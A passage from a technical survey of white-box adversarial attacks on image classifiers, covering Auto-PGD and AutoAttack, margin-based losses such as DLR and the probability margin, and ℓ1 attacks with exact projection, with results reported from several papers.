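1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In a first period of 22 steps, for instance, at least 17 must have raised it for the step size to pass.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects some cycles that the first misses. For example, the attack may loop through four points, with the loss rising three times and then dropping back to where it began. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so the first condition does not apply, even though the attack is making no progress. A newly halved step size gets one extra period before the second condition can apply to it.

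Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it restarts from the best point found so far. Smaller steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best candidate.

Since the checkpoints are fractions of $N$, a longer run spends more iterations exploring. Croce and Hein observed that when the total number of iterations is larger, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. In a fixed-step attack, the first 50 iterations are the same whether the run lasts 50 iterations or 1,000.

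### How much the adaptive step gains

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$.

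The average gain is under one percentage point, but the results for individual models explain why an adaptive step is useful. These are robust accuracies, in per cent, with PGD run without momentum:

| Model | PGD, $\varepsilon/10$ | PGD, $\varepsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\varepsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75 | 90.88 | 91.97 | 89.40 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 |
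| "Free" adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 | 43.30 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 62.03 |

Each of the three step sizes is the best fixed choice for at least one of these models, and an evaluator can't tell in advance which to use. Auto-PGD does better than all three on the first three models without any tuning, but does worse than the largest fixed step on the feature-scattering model. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the gradient, which would favour something closer to random search. Step size explains only part of the error on this model, since the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced its accuracy to 36.64%, more than 20 points below the lowest accuracy the table gives for it.

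*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found Auto-PGD stronger than PGD with a fixed step. It tested the attacks on two network architectures with four kinds of adversarial training on three data sets. In all 24 combinations, Auto-PGD had a higher success rate than PGD with a step of 2/255, by about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 model, 0.73% of the images in the data set were broken by Auto-PGD but not by PGD, and less than 0.03% by PGD but not by Auto-PGD. Both attacks used 500 iterations, but Auto-PGD divided them among ten restarts while PGD used them all in one run, so some of the gain may come from the restarts. In another test, where Auto-PGD had five restarts, it did poorly with 20 iterations or fewer, which left at most four per restart.

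Doldo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that fixed-step PGD was stronger than Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models. However, their Auto-PGD figures look unreliable. For a CIFAR-10 model published by Carmon and colleagues in 2019, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD, whereas Croce and Hein measured 61.47%. Both papers report about 62% under fixed-step PGD, so the error probably lies in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD. They fairly point out that PGD would have been stronger in the original comparison if it had restarted after each cycle, though their results suggest a gain of a few tenths of a point.

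### AutoAttack

Even a well-chosen step can't rescue an attack that relies on a misleading gradient. Croce and Hein therefore combined Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, has four parts:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run per image.
- Targeted Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that compares the model's raw class scores. It makes one run for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
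- Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It uses nine target classes as well.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

Each run of the first three attacks has 100 iterations. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The four attacks fail on different models. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on the model where it did worst relative to that best result. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy fell short by 89 percentage points, Square Attack by 70, FAB by 59 and targeted Auto-PGD by less than 12. One CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and would have seemed highly robust to an evaluator who ran only that attack, but targeted Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

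Fixed settings also make results comparable between papers, and AutoAttack has become the standard test for new defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it through RobustBench to evaluate a defence based on a different way of learning. Researchers in neighbouring fields use it too. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how models leak their training data, uses it to measure robustness.

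People shorten AutoAttack to save time. Wang, whose 76.4% result came up earlier, left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. This raised the measured accuracies of both the new model and its competitors by about half a point compared with RobustBench, which matters when the leading models are only a point or two apart. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the adapted attack on MeanSparse showed why a defence with unusual components needs more than that.

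### Replacing the sign step

Auto-PGD changes the step size but keeps the sign under an ℓ∞ limit. The sign discards the size of each gradient entry, and an attack might do better by keeping that size. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first tried removing the sign, which weakened the attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy after seven steps was 44.54% without the sign and 43.19% with ordinary PGD. By then, 59.1% of coordinates had reached their limits without the sign, compared with 86.9% with it.

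Their solution, raw gradient descent, keeps a second, unclipped copy of the perturbation. It clips this copy to compute the gradient but adds the gradient to the unclipped values. Suppose a coordinate has a limit of 8 and its unclipped value has reached 20. A gradient step of −3 lowers the unclipped value to 17, and the coordinate stays at 8. Ordinary clipping would have reset the value to 8, so the same step would have moved it to 5. On the same model, this method reduced robust accuracy to 42.88%.

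The new method's advantage is largest in the early steps. After one step, robust accuracy was 55.65% with the new method and 65.51% with PGD, although PGD started from a random point and the new method from the original image. By 20 steps, the gap had largely closed. Yang and colleagues also replaced the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD attack with their update. Across 11 models, final robust accuracy fell by 0 to 0.33 percentage points. The method is therefore most useful when an attack is limited to a few steps, as in adversarial training.

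More recent methods are designed to shrink the effective step. Tao and colleagues give each coordinate its own multiplier, which can fall but never rise, and make the overall step at iteration $t$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. They prove that for a concave loss the average iterate after $T$ steps approaches the maximum, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) similarly scales each coordinate's step by its accumulated past gradients.

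Tao and colleagues focused mainly on transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the success rate of the basic iterative method against a second network fell from 37.1% after 2 steps to 15.5% after 20. They attribute the drop to the step size, but longer attacks may also exploit quirks of the first network that the second does not share. Under either explanation, the drop does not mean that the attack became weaker against the first network, so these results are weak evidence about white-box robust accuracy.

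In that setting, Liu and colleagues gained more by changing the loss than Auto-PGD did by changing the step size. Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), uses an ordinary sign step of 2/255 but changes the loss in stages during the run. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the success rate on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD was 56.55% for PGD, 57.28% for Auto-PGD and 58.79% for SDM. SDM led Auto-PGD by about five points for three other kinds of adversarial training on the same network and data. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 16/255 or more on the PGD-trained model, Auto-PGD was slightly ahead.

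## Margin losses: what the attack maximises

Most of the attacks described so far raise the cross-entropy loss, but this does not always make the model give a wrong answer, which is what the attacker wants. Several other losses measure more directly how close the model is to an error.

### High loss without an error

A classifier gives each class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The classifier makes an error when another class has a higher probability than $y$, but the cross-entropy depends only on $p_y$.

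Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example in which the two come apart. With ten classes, it could look like this:

- **Output A:** The true class has a probability of 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The model is right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21.
- **Output B:** The true class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. The model is wrong, and the cross-entropy is 0.71.

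An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose A, although only B is an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same example to argue that the usual approach is efficient but misaligned with the attacker's goal.

With $K$ classes, the model is wrong whenever the true class has probability below $1/K$, because some other class must then be above $1/K$. It is right whenever that probability is above one half. In between, where the cross-entropy lies between $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\log K$, the model may be right or wrong. This range is empty for two classes, but extends to 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the choice of loss should matter more when there are more classes.

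The example proves only that the problem can occur. In practice, both outputs would have to be reachable within the perturbation set.

Robey and colleagues propose maximising the margin $z_j - z_y$ over every allowed perturbation and every wrong class $j$. The perturbation that gives the largest margin is an adversarial example if that margin is positive, and otherwise the set contains none. Their attack runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. They report that it matches AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 models. However, a gradient search may miss the true maximum, so failing to find a positive margin doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. The attack would also need 999 searches per image for an ImageNet model.

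### The losses and their gradients

In this section, $m$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, and $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ are the classes in descending order of logit. All gradients below are with respect to the input.

**Cross-entropy** lowers the true class's logit and raises all the others in proportion to their probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}} = (p_y-1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla z_i .$$

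**The logit margin**, which comes from Carlini and Wagner, involves only two classes and is positive exactly when the model is wrong:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = z_m - z_y, \qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{CW}} = \nabla z_m - \nabla z_y .$$

**The difference of logits ratio (DLR)**, from Croce and Hein, divides that margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{z_m - z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} .$$

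While the model is still right, its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{(z_y-z_{\pi_3})\nabla z_m - (z_m-z_{\pi_3})\nabla z_y - (z_y-z_m)\nabla z_{\pi_3}}{(z_y-z_{\pi_3})^2} .$$

**The probability margin** uses probabilities in place of logits:

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_m - p_y, \qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_m\nabla z_m - p_y\nabla z_y + (p_y-p_m)\sum_i p_i\nabla z_i .$$

**The minimal difference (MD) loss** is for targeted attacks, which minimise it. For a target class $t$, it adds up the amounts by which other logits exceed the target's:

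$$L_{\mathrm{MD}} = \sum_{i\neq t}\max(0,\; z_i+\kappa-z_t), \qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{MD}} = \sum_{i\in H}(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_t).$$

Here $\kappa = 10^{-15}$ makes a tie count as a failure, and $H$ contains the classes whose logits are at least as high as the target's.

Suppose a model gives the logits (6, 4, 1, 0) and the first class is the true one. The probabilities are about 0.874, 0.118, 0.006 and 0.002. Multiplying every logit by 10 changes none of the model's decisions, but it affects the untargeted losses very differently:

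| Loss | Value at (6, 4, 1, 0) | Weights on the four logit gradients | Value at (60, 40, 10, 0) | Size of input gradient after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.135 | −0.126, 0.118, 0.006, 0.002 | 0.000000002 | 6 million times smaller |
| Logit margin | −2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −20 | 10 times larger |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.12, 0.20, −0.08, 0 | −0.4 | unchanged |
| Probability margin | −0.755 | −0.214, 0.208, 0.004, 0.002 | −1.000 | 5 million times smaller |

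### Gradient masking by logit scale

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not matter to a sign step, which uses only the sign of each entry. But computers store numbers with limited precision. At (60, 40, 10, 0), the true class's probability is about two billionths below 1. The usual 32-bit format rounds it to exactly 1, which removes the term that lowers the true class's logit. If the original logits are multiplied by 100 instead, the runner-up's probability is $e^{-200}$, which is too small for the format to represent, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the attack can't move. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because the attack has no usable gradient.

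Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Targeted Auto-PGD on DLR reduced it to 41.16%. In a separate test with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, they found that just dividing the logits by factors of up to 1,000 made the attack far more effective.

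Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) build this correction into the loss in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. An earlier method, MIFPE, divides the logits by the gap between the two highest before computing the cross-entropy, and treats the gap as a constant when taking the gradient. Both (6, 4, 1, 0) and (60, 40, 10, 0) become (3, 2, 0.5, 0), so the logits' scale no longer affects the loss. The newer version, T-MIFPE, also recalculates a multiplier at every step to limit the relative rounding error. On the network with the vanishing gradient, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.12% with T-MIFPE and 40.07% with the plain logit margin. The logit margin does well here despite depending on scale, because making a gradient ten times larger does not change its sign.

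On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models tested under an ℓ∞ limit, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than cross-entropy did. Yu and colleagues also attribute this to rounding errors, but for models with moderate confidence, the way T-MIFPE rescales the logits seems a more likely cause. As an attack approaches the decision boundary, the gap between the top two logits shrinks, so dividing the logits by that gap makes them larger. This concentrates the gradient on the true class and the runner-up, so the loss behaves more like a logit margin while keeping some weight on other classes. On one of the strongest models, accuracy was 67.96% with cross-entropy, 66.70% with the logit margin and 65.95% with T-MIFPE.

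### Where DLR falls short

DLR can rise without bringing the model any closer to an error. If the two lowest logits in the example both fell to −4, DLR would go from −0.4 to −0.2, even though the true class would still lead by 2. DLR also needs at least three classes.

A targeted attack can't simply replace $z_m$ with the target's logit in the DLR formula. If the target were the third-highest class, the numerator and denominator would have the same size, and the loss would stay at −1 with no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use

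$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}^{\,t} = \frac{2\,(z_t-z_y)}{2z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}-z_{\pi_4}},$$

which requires four classes. They compared nine runs of this version, each with a different target, with five restarts of the untargeted one. The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST, by as much as 12.5 points. They used nearly twice the computation, but restarts rarely gain that much, so searching for each wrong class separately probably helped.

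Studies disagree on whether DLR is better than the logit margin. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with both losses on 43 models and found DLR stronger on average, with a robust accuracy of 48.53% compared with 49.46% for the margin. On individual models, the margin was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and at most 5 points stronger. Yu and colleagues found the margin stronger on all 30 of their models, usually by less than a point. Croce and Hein's collection contained more defences that distort gradients, and DLR may be better against those. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, DLR was also weaker than cross-entropy on three of the 15 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit and on all five MNIST models.

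### The minimal difference loss

*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) identifies a different problem with the logit margin in targeted attacks. Of the target class's rivals, the targeted version lowers only the one with the highest logit. Another rival can then take the lead, and lowering that one may let the first return. In one CIFAR-10 attack aimed at class 7, classes 8 and 9 kept alternating in first place and class 7 never got ahead. In tests of one defended model at various perturbation limits, 226 of 512 images had some limit at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

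The MD loss avoids this by lowering the logits of all classes above the target at once. If the target in the earlier example is the last class, with a logit of 0, the targeted logit margin is 6, and a gradient step on it lowers only the first class's logit relative to the target's. The MD loss is $6+4+1=11$, and a gradient step on it lowers all three higher logits relative to the target's. Depending on the data set and model, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples with the MD loss than with the earlier losses.

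These percentages are relative to the number of successful attacks, which was small on ImageNet because each attack targeted a random one of the 999 wrong classes. Per 50,000 attempts at a limit of 8/255, attacks using the MD loss succeeded on 40 images where those using the logit margin failed, and failed on 2 where those using the margin succeeded. The net gain of 38 is about 12% more successes, but less than 0.1% of all attempts.

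### Putting the limit into the objective

Lin and colleagues also argued that projection can harm an attack. PGD computes its gradient without accounting for the box constraint, and clipping then removes part of the step. The gradient may keep pushing coordinates outwards even when successful perturbations lie in another direction inside the box.

Their alternative, Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), lets the perturbation leave the box and adds a penalty for doing so. It minimises

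$$w\,L_{\mathrm{MD}} + (1-w)\sum_i o_i^2,$$

where $o_i$ is the distance by which coordinate $i$ lies outside its permitted interval. The weight $w$ starts at 0.1 and halves at any step where a coordinate is more than a threshold distance outside. The threshold also shrinks during the run, so the perturbation gradually moves back towards the box. After an initial sign step, CGD uses Adam, an optimiser that takes account of gradient sizes and past gradients.

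CGD found 0.9% to 4.2% more targeted adversarial examples than the best earlier version of Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, and 8.6% to 13.6% more on ImageNet. It also took 11% to 19% less time.

On a box, projection can undo an attack's progress if the step is too long. After clipping, each coordinate either stays where it is or moves in the direction of its gradient, so a short enough step cannot lower a smooth loss. Suppose an attack maximises $a+b-(a-b)^2$, starting from (8, 8), with upper limits of 8 for $a$ and 12 for $b$. The loss is 16 and both gradients are 1. A step of 2 leads to (10, 10), where the loss would be 20, but clipping changes this to (8, 10), where the loss is 14. With a step of 0.5, clipping gives (8, 8.5), and the loss rises to 16.25. Auto-PGD shortens its steps when progress slows, which deals with much of the problem.

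The experiments don't isolate the effect of removing projection either. Most of CGD's advantage came from the MD loss. When Auto-PGD used the same loss, CGD found only 0.3% to 1.3% more examples, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of 16 tests. On ImageNet at 8/255, the difference was about four images per 50,000 attempts. CGD also replaced the sign step with Adam, and Lin and colleagues tuned its threshold for each model. At every iteration, the program still rounds and clips a copy of the image, then checks whether that copy fools the model.

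*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that suggests the opposite. It used Adam with a smooth function that keeps each coordinate within the perturbation limit, so only the image range needed clipping. In all 48 comparisons, across six models and eight attacks, this was 0.6 to 6.5 points weaker than ordinary sign steps with projection. The method differs from CGD, so the result does not refute Lin and colleagues, but it shows that avoiding projection is not enough to make an attack stronger. Projecting onto a box takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to avoid it.

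### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues' main proposal is the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). An attack on cross-entropy raises the logits of all the wrong classes, while an attack on the logit margin raises only one. The gradient of the probability margin is a weighted combination of two cross-entropy gradients, one leading away from the true class and one towards the runner-up. The weights are the two classes' current probabilities, which change during the attack.

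PMA starts from a random point and takes 100 sign steps in two stages:

1. For the first 25 steps, it uses only one half of the loss. The default single run lowers $p_y$; with restarts, every second run raises $p_m$ instead.
2. For the remaining 75 steps, it maximises $p_m-p_y$.

Within each stage, the step size falls from $2\varepsilon$ to nearly zero along a cosine curve. Dividing the 100 steps among several restarts made the attack weaker. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 67.72% with one run and 68.18% with five.

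Xie and colleagues tested 29 highly ranked models from RobustBench. To isolate the effect of the loss, they first ran PGD and Auto-PGD with each loss. The probability margin gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. The reduction averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet and was around 0.2 on most CIFAR-10 models, which would fit the choice of loss mattering more when there are more classes.

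The complete attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Much of its strength comes from the two-stage design, which Xie and colleagues took from an earlier attack based on the logit margin. On the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 71.94% under ordinary PGD with the logit margin, 71.14% under the earlier two-stage attack, and 71.10% under PMA.

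PMA was fast enough for Xie and colleagues to run it on a million web images, which would have taken months with AutoAttack. The images had no labels, so an attack counted as a success if it changed the model's prediction. The share of predictions that stayed the same was about 4 to 12 percentage points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy.

As the table of losses showed, when logits are large, the probability margin's gradient shrinks almost as badly as cross-entropy's. The tests covered only adversarially trained models, so they give little evidence about defences that inflate their logits. An evaluator who suspects such a defence should rescale the logits, or use the logit margin or DLR loss.

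### When the loss matters more than the number of steps

If the gradient is zero, extra steps don't help. In Croce and Hein's broader comparison, changing the loss also did more than improving the step size. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 5.5 points, while replacing the best fixed step with Auto-PGD's schedule lowered it by less than one point. Much of the 5.5-point drop comes from defences with distorted gradients, but a better loss also helps on ordinary adversarially trained models. On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit, 100 steps with T-MIFPE gave an accuracy within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's, which takes at least 4,900 steps.

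In short attacks, the number of steps matters more than the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that going from 7 steps to 20 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4.2 points, a larger drop than changing the loss usually causes on a model with useful gradients. An evaluator should therefore add steps until the accuracy levels off, and then try other losses. Under ℓ2 limits, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between losses. On the MNIST models that Yu and colleagues tested, changing the loss changed accuracy by about a point at most, while AutoAttack lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points more than T-MIFPE. Croce and Hein found that the gradient-free Square Attack was the strongest part of AutoAttack on MNIST.

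Even a loss that does well on average misses images that others break. Lin and colleagues tested Auto-PGD on a CIFAR-10 model with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Out of 10,000 images, it broke 522 with cross-entropy that it missed with DLR, and 258 with DLR that it missed with cross-entropy. Each of their five attacks broke some images that the other four did not, which is why ensembles combine several losses. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with targeted Auto-PGD and measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. Adding more attacks soon brought little further improvement. An ensemble of 17 attacks beat AutoAttack by 0.99 points on one CIFAR-10 model but by at most 0.18 on the other nine.

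AutoAttack still uses cross-entropy partly because of randomised defences, whose output can change between runs on the same image. A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary may fool such a model on one run and fail on the next. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomised defences, Auto-PGD was stronger with cross-entropy than with DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

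## A total budget inside the image range: the ℓ1 attack

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image, and its usual value for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 12$. An attacker could use it to move 12 of the 3,072 coordinates across their whole range, or to change all of them by about 1/255. Each coordinate must also stay between 0 and 1. Earlier ℓ1 attacks enforced the budget and this range one after the other. *Mind the Box*, by Croce and Hein, enforces them together, which changes both the projection and the best direction for a step.

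### The exact projection

Let $v$ be the perturbation that a gradient step proposes. The room $r_i$ is how far coordinate $i$ can move in the proposed direction before it reaches the end of the image range, so it is $1-x_i$ if $v_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if $v_i$ is negative. The closest permitted perturbation never moves a coordinate in the opposite direction, because that would use up budget and end further from the proposal. Only the size $w_i$ of each change remains to be found:

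$$\min_w \; \tfrac12\sum_i (|v_i|-w_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i \le \varepsilon,\quad 0\le w_i\le r_i .$$

Without the budget, each coordinate would be a separate problem. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ makes them separate again by charging a price for every unit of change:

$$\tfrac12\sum_i (|v_i|-w_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i w_i-\varepsilon\Big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, each term is a parabola in $w_i$ with its lowest point at $|v_i|-\lambda$. If that point lies outside the interval from 0 to $r_i$, the best value is the nearer end. Therefore

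$$w_i(\lambda) = \min\{\max\{|v_i|-\lambda,\,0\},\; r_i\}.$$

This is a soft threshold, which subtracts the same amount from every magnitude and stops at zero, followed by clipping to the image range. The total change falls continuously as $\lambda$ rises. If the total is within the budget at $\lambda = 0$, clipping alone gives the answer. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is chosen so that the total after clipping equals $\varepsilon$. Sorting or bisection finds this value in about the time needed to project onto the ℓ1 ball alone. Restoring the original signs gives the projected perturbation.

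For example, let $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5)$, with a proposed change of $(0.8, 0.5, 0.1)$ and a budget of 0.6. The room in the proposed directions is $(0.1, 0.5, 0.5)$.

| Method | Amount subtracted | Result | Budget spent | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ℓ1 ball, then clip | 0.35 | (0.1, 0.15, 0) | 0.25 | 0.789 |
| Clip, then project onto the ℓ1 ball | 0.033 | (0.067, 0.467, 0.067) | 0.6 | 0.735 |
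| Exact projection | 0.05 | (0.1, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.6 | 0.704 |

Projecting onto the ball first gives $(0.45, 0.15, 0)$. The first coordinate takes three quarters of the budget but can use only 0.1 of it, and clipping discards the rest. Clipping first uses the whole budget, but it subtracts from the first coordinate after that coordinate has been cut to 0.1. The exact method subtracts 0.05 from the original 0.8, which leaves 0.75. This is still above the limit of 0.1, so the first coordinate ends at 0.1.

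### The cost of clipping last

Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the image range never uses more of the budget than the exact projection does. When the proposal exceeds the budget and its projection onto the ball falls outside the image range, this shortcut uses strictly less than the exact projection if either the exact projection uses the full budget or at least one coordinate has a non-zero proposed change that stays within the image range.

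The ball projection chooses its $\lambda$ as if every coordinate could use its full share. Once the image range has cut some shares, a smaller $\lambda$ meets the budget and leaves every coordinate's change at least as large. In the example, the exact result $(0.1, 0.45, 0.05)$ is at least as large as $(0.1, 0.15, 0)$ in every position.

Croce and Hein describe this as hiding part of the permitted set from the attack. In principle, the attack can still reach every permitted point, because the shortcut leaves such points unchanged. But a step that overshoots the image range tends to land well inside the set rather than on the boundary, where the whole budget is used. In a simulation with random images and steps, the exact projection stayed on the boundary, while the shortcut ended far inside it if the step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates. The simulated steps had a total length of $\varepsilon$,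 about four times that of the steps in SLIDE, the main earlier attack, so the simulation probably overstates how much of the budget SLIDE leaves unused.

The image range matters less under the other norms because single coordinates usually change less. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a coordinate can change by at most about 0.03, whereas an ℓ1 attack can change one from 0 to 1.

### The steepest step

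The best step for a linear loss also depends on whether the attack accounts for the image range. Under an ℓ1 budget alone, each unit of change to coordinate $i$ raises the loss by $|g_i|$, so the best step puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$. With a budget of 12, that coordinate would move by 12, but the image range allows it to move by at most 1.

Inside the image range, the attacker moves the coordinate with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. With the image and budget from the example and a gradient of $(5, 3, 1)$, the steepest step within the ℓ1 ball alone is $(0.6, 0, 0)$. Clipping to the image range reduces this step to $(0.1, 0, 0)$, which raises a linear loss by 0.5. The steepest step within both limits is $(0.1, 0.5, 0)$, which raises the loss by 2.

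Croce and Hein calculated how many coordinates this step changes on average if pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each coordinate can then move by one half on average, so the number should be near $2\varepsilon$. For a budget of 12, the exact expectation is about 24.7. For any budget up to about half the number of coordinates, the expectation is at least $(\lfloor 3\varepsilon\rfloor+1)/2$. Pixel values in real images are not spread evenly, and the right number for a given image depends on its pixels and gradient.

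### SLIDE: a fixed share of coordinates

Attackers had already moved away from single-coordinate steps for practical reasons. As Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out, an attack that changes one coordinate at a time needs far too many iterations. Their attack, Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE), updates a fixed share of the coordinates at once:

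$$\delta \leftarrow P\big(\delta + \alpha\, e/\|e\|_1\big).$$

Here $e_i$ is the sign of the gradient for coordinates whose gradient magnitude is above a chosen percentile, and 0 for the rest. The default on CIFAR-10 is the top 1%, or about 31 coordinates. Dividing by $\|e\|_1$ splits the step length $\alpha$ equally among the selected coordinates. With the step of 3.06 that Croce and Hein used for a budget of 12, each one moves by about 0.1.

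SLIDE partly accounts for the image range by skipping any coordinate already at 0 or 1 that the gradient would push further out. But a coordinate near 0 or 1 can still overshoot, and the projection $P$ applies the ball and image-range constraints one after the other.

The best share of coordinates for SLIDE to change per step varies between models. Croce and Hein tried five values from 0.1% to 10% on 12 CIFAR-10 models. The default of 1% was best on eight, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A bad choice can make a weak model look robust. One model's accuracy was 14.2% when SLIDE changed 1% of the coordinates and 59.4% when it changed 10%. On ImageNet, they had to tune the share again and chose 0.1%.

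### ℓ1-APGD: an adaptive share and shrinking budgets

ℓ1-APGD applies the idea of Auto-PGD to ℓ1 budgets. It keeps SLIDE's form of update, without momentum, but uses the exact projection and adjusts both the number of coordinates and the step size. It starts with many coordinates to make fast progress, then concentrates on fewer.

- **Number of coordinates:** The first updates change 20% of the coordinates, which is about 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of the run, the attack counts how many coordinates differ from the original image in the best perturbation so far, and divides that number by 1.5 to set the size of the next updates.
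- **Step size:** The first step has length $\varepsilon$. At each checkpoint, the attack compares the new number of coordinates with the previous one. If it is at least 95% as large, the step size is divided by 1.5, down to a minimum of $\varepsilon/10$. If it has fallen further, the step size returns to $\varepsilon$ and the search resumes from the best point.

For example, if the best perturbation changes 300 coordinates, the next updates will change 200. If the previous updates changed 205, the perturbation has almost stopped getting sparser, and the step shrinks from 12 to 8. If they changed 250, the perturbation is still getting sparser, and long steps can reach new parts of the set. Auto-PGD instead shortens the step based on changes in the loss.

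The exact projection also matters more when a step changes fewer coordinates. A step of 12 spread over 614 coordinates moves each by only 0.02, so few overshoot the image range by much, but the same step spread over 25 coordinates moves each by almost half the range. Croce and Hein found that the later updates changed about $2\varepsilon$ coordinates on average, close to the theoretical value, although the method does not enforce this.

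The stronger version of the attack spends the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of $3\varepsilon$, the next 30% with $2\varepsilon$ and the last 40% with $\varepsilon$, always inside the image range. At each change, it projects the current result onto the smaller set and continues from there. The points with the highest loss tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the permitted set, which take many iterations to find. These points lie inside the larger ℓ1 balls, where the search can approach them from more directions. Only perturbations from the last phase count as successes.

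### Results on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 1,000 test images and 12 models. To isolate the effect of the projection, they ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and another earlier attack on two of the models with both the exact projection and the shortcut. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every case. The gain was slight for the earlier attacks and larger for ℓ1-APGD, especially on the model trained against ℓ2 attacks. Most of ℓ1-APGD's lead over SLIDE therefore comes from its adaptive rules, which work better with the exact projection. On these two models, ℓ1-APGD did better with 25 steps than the earlier attacks did with 100.

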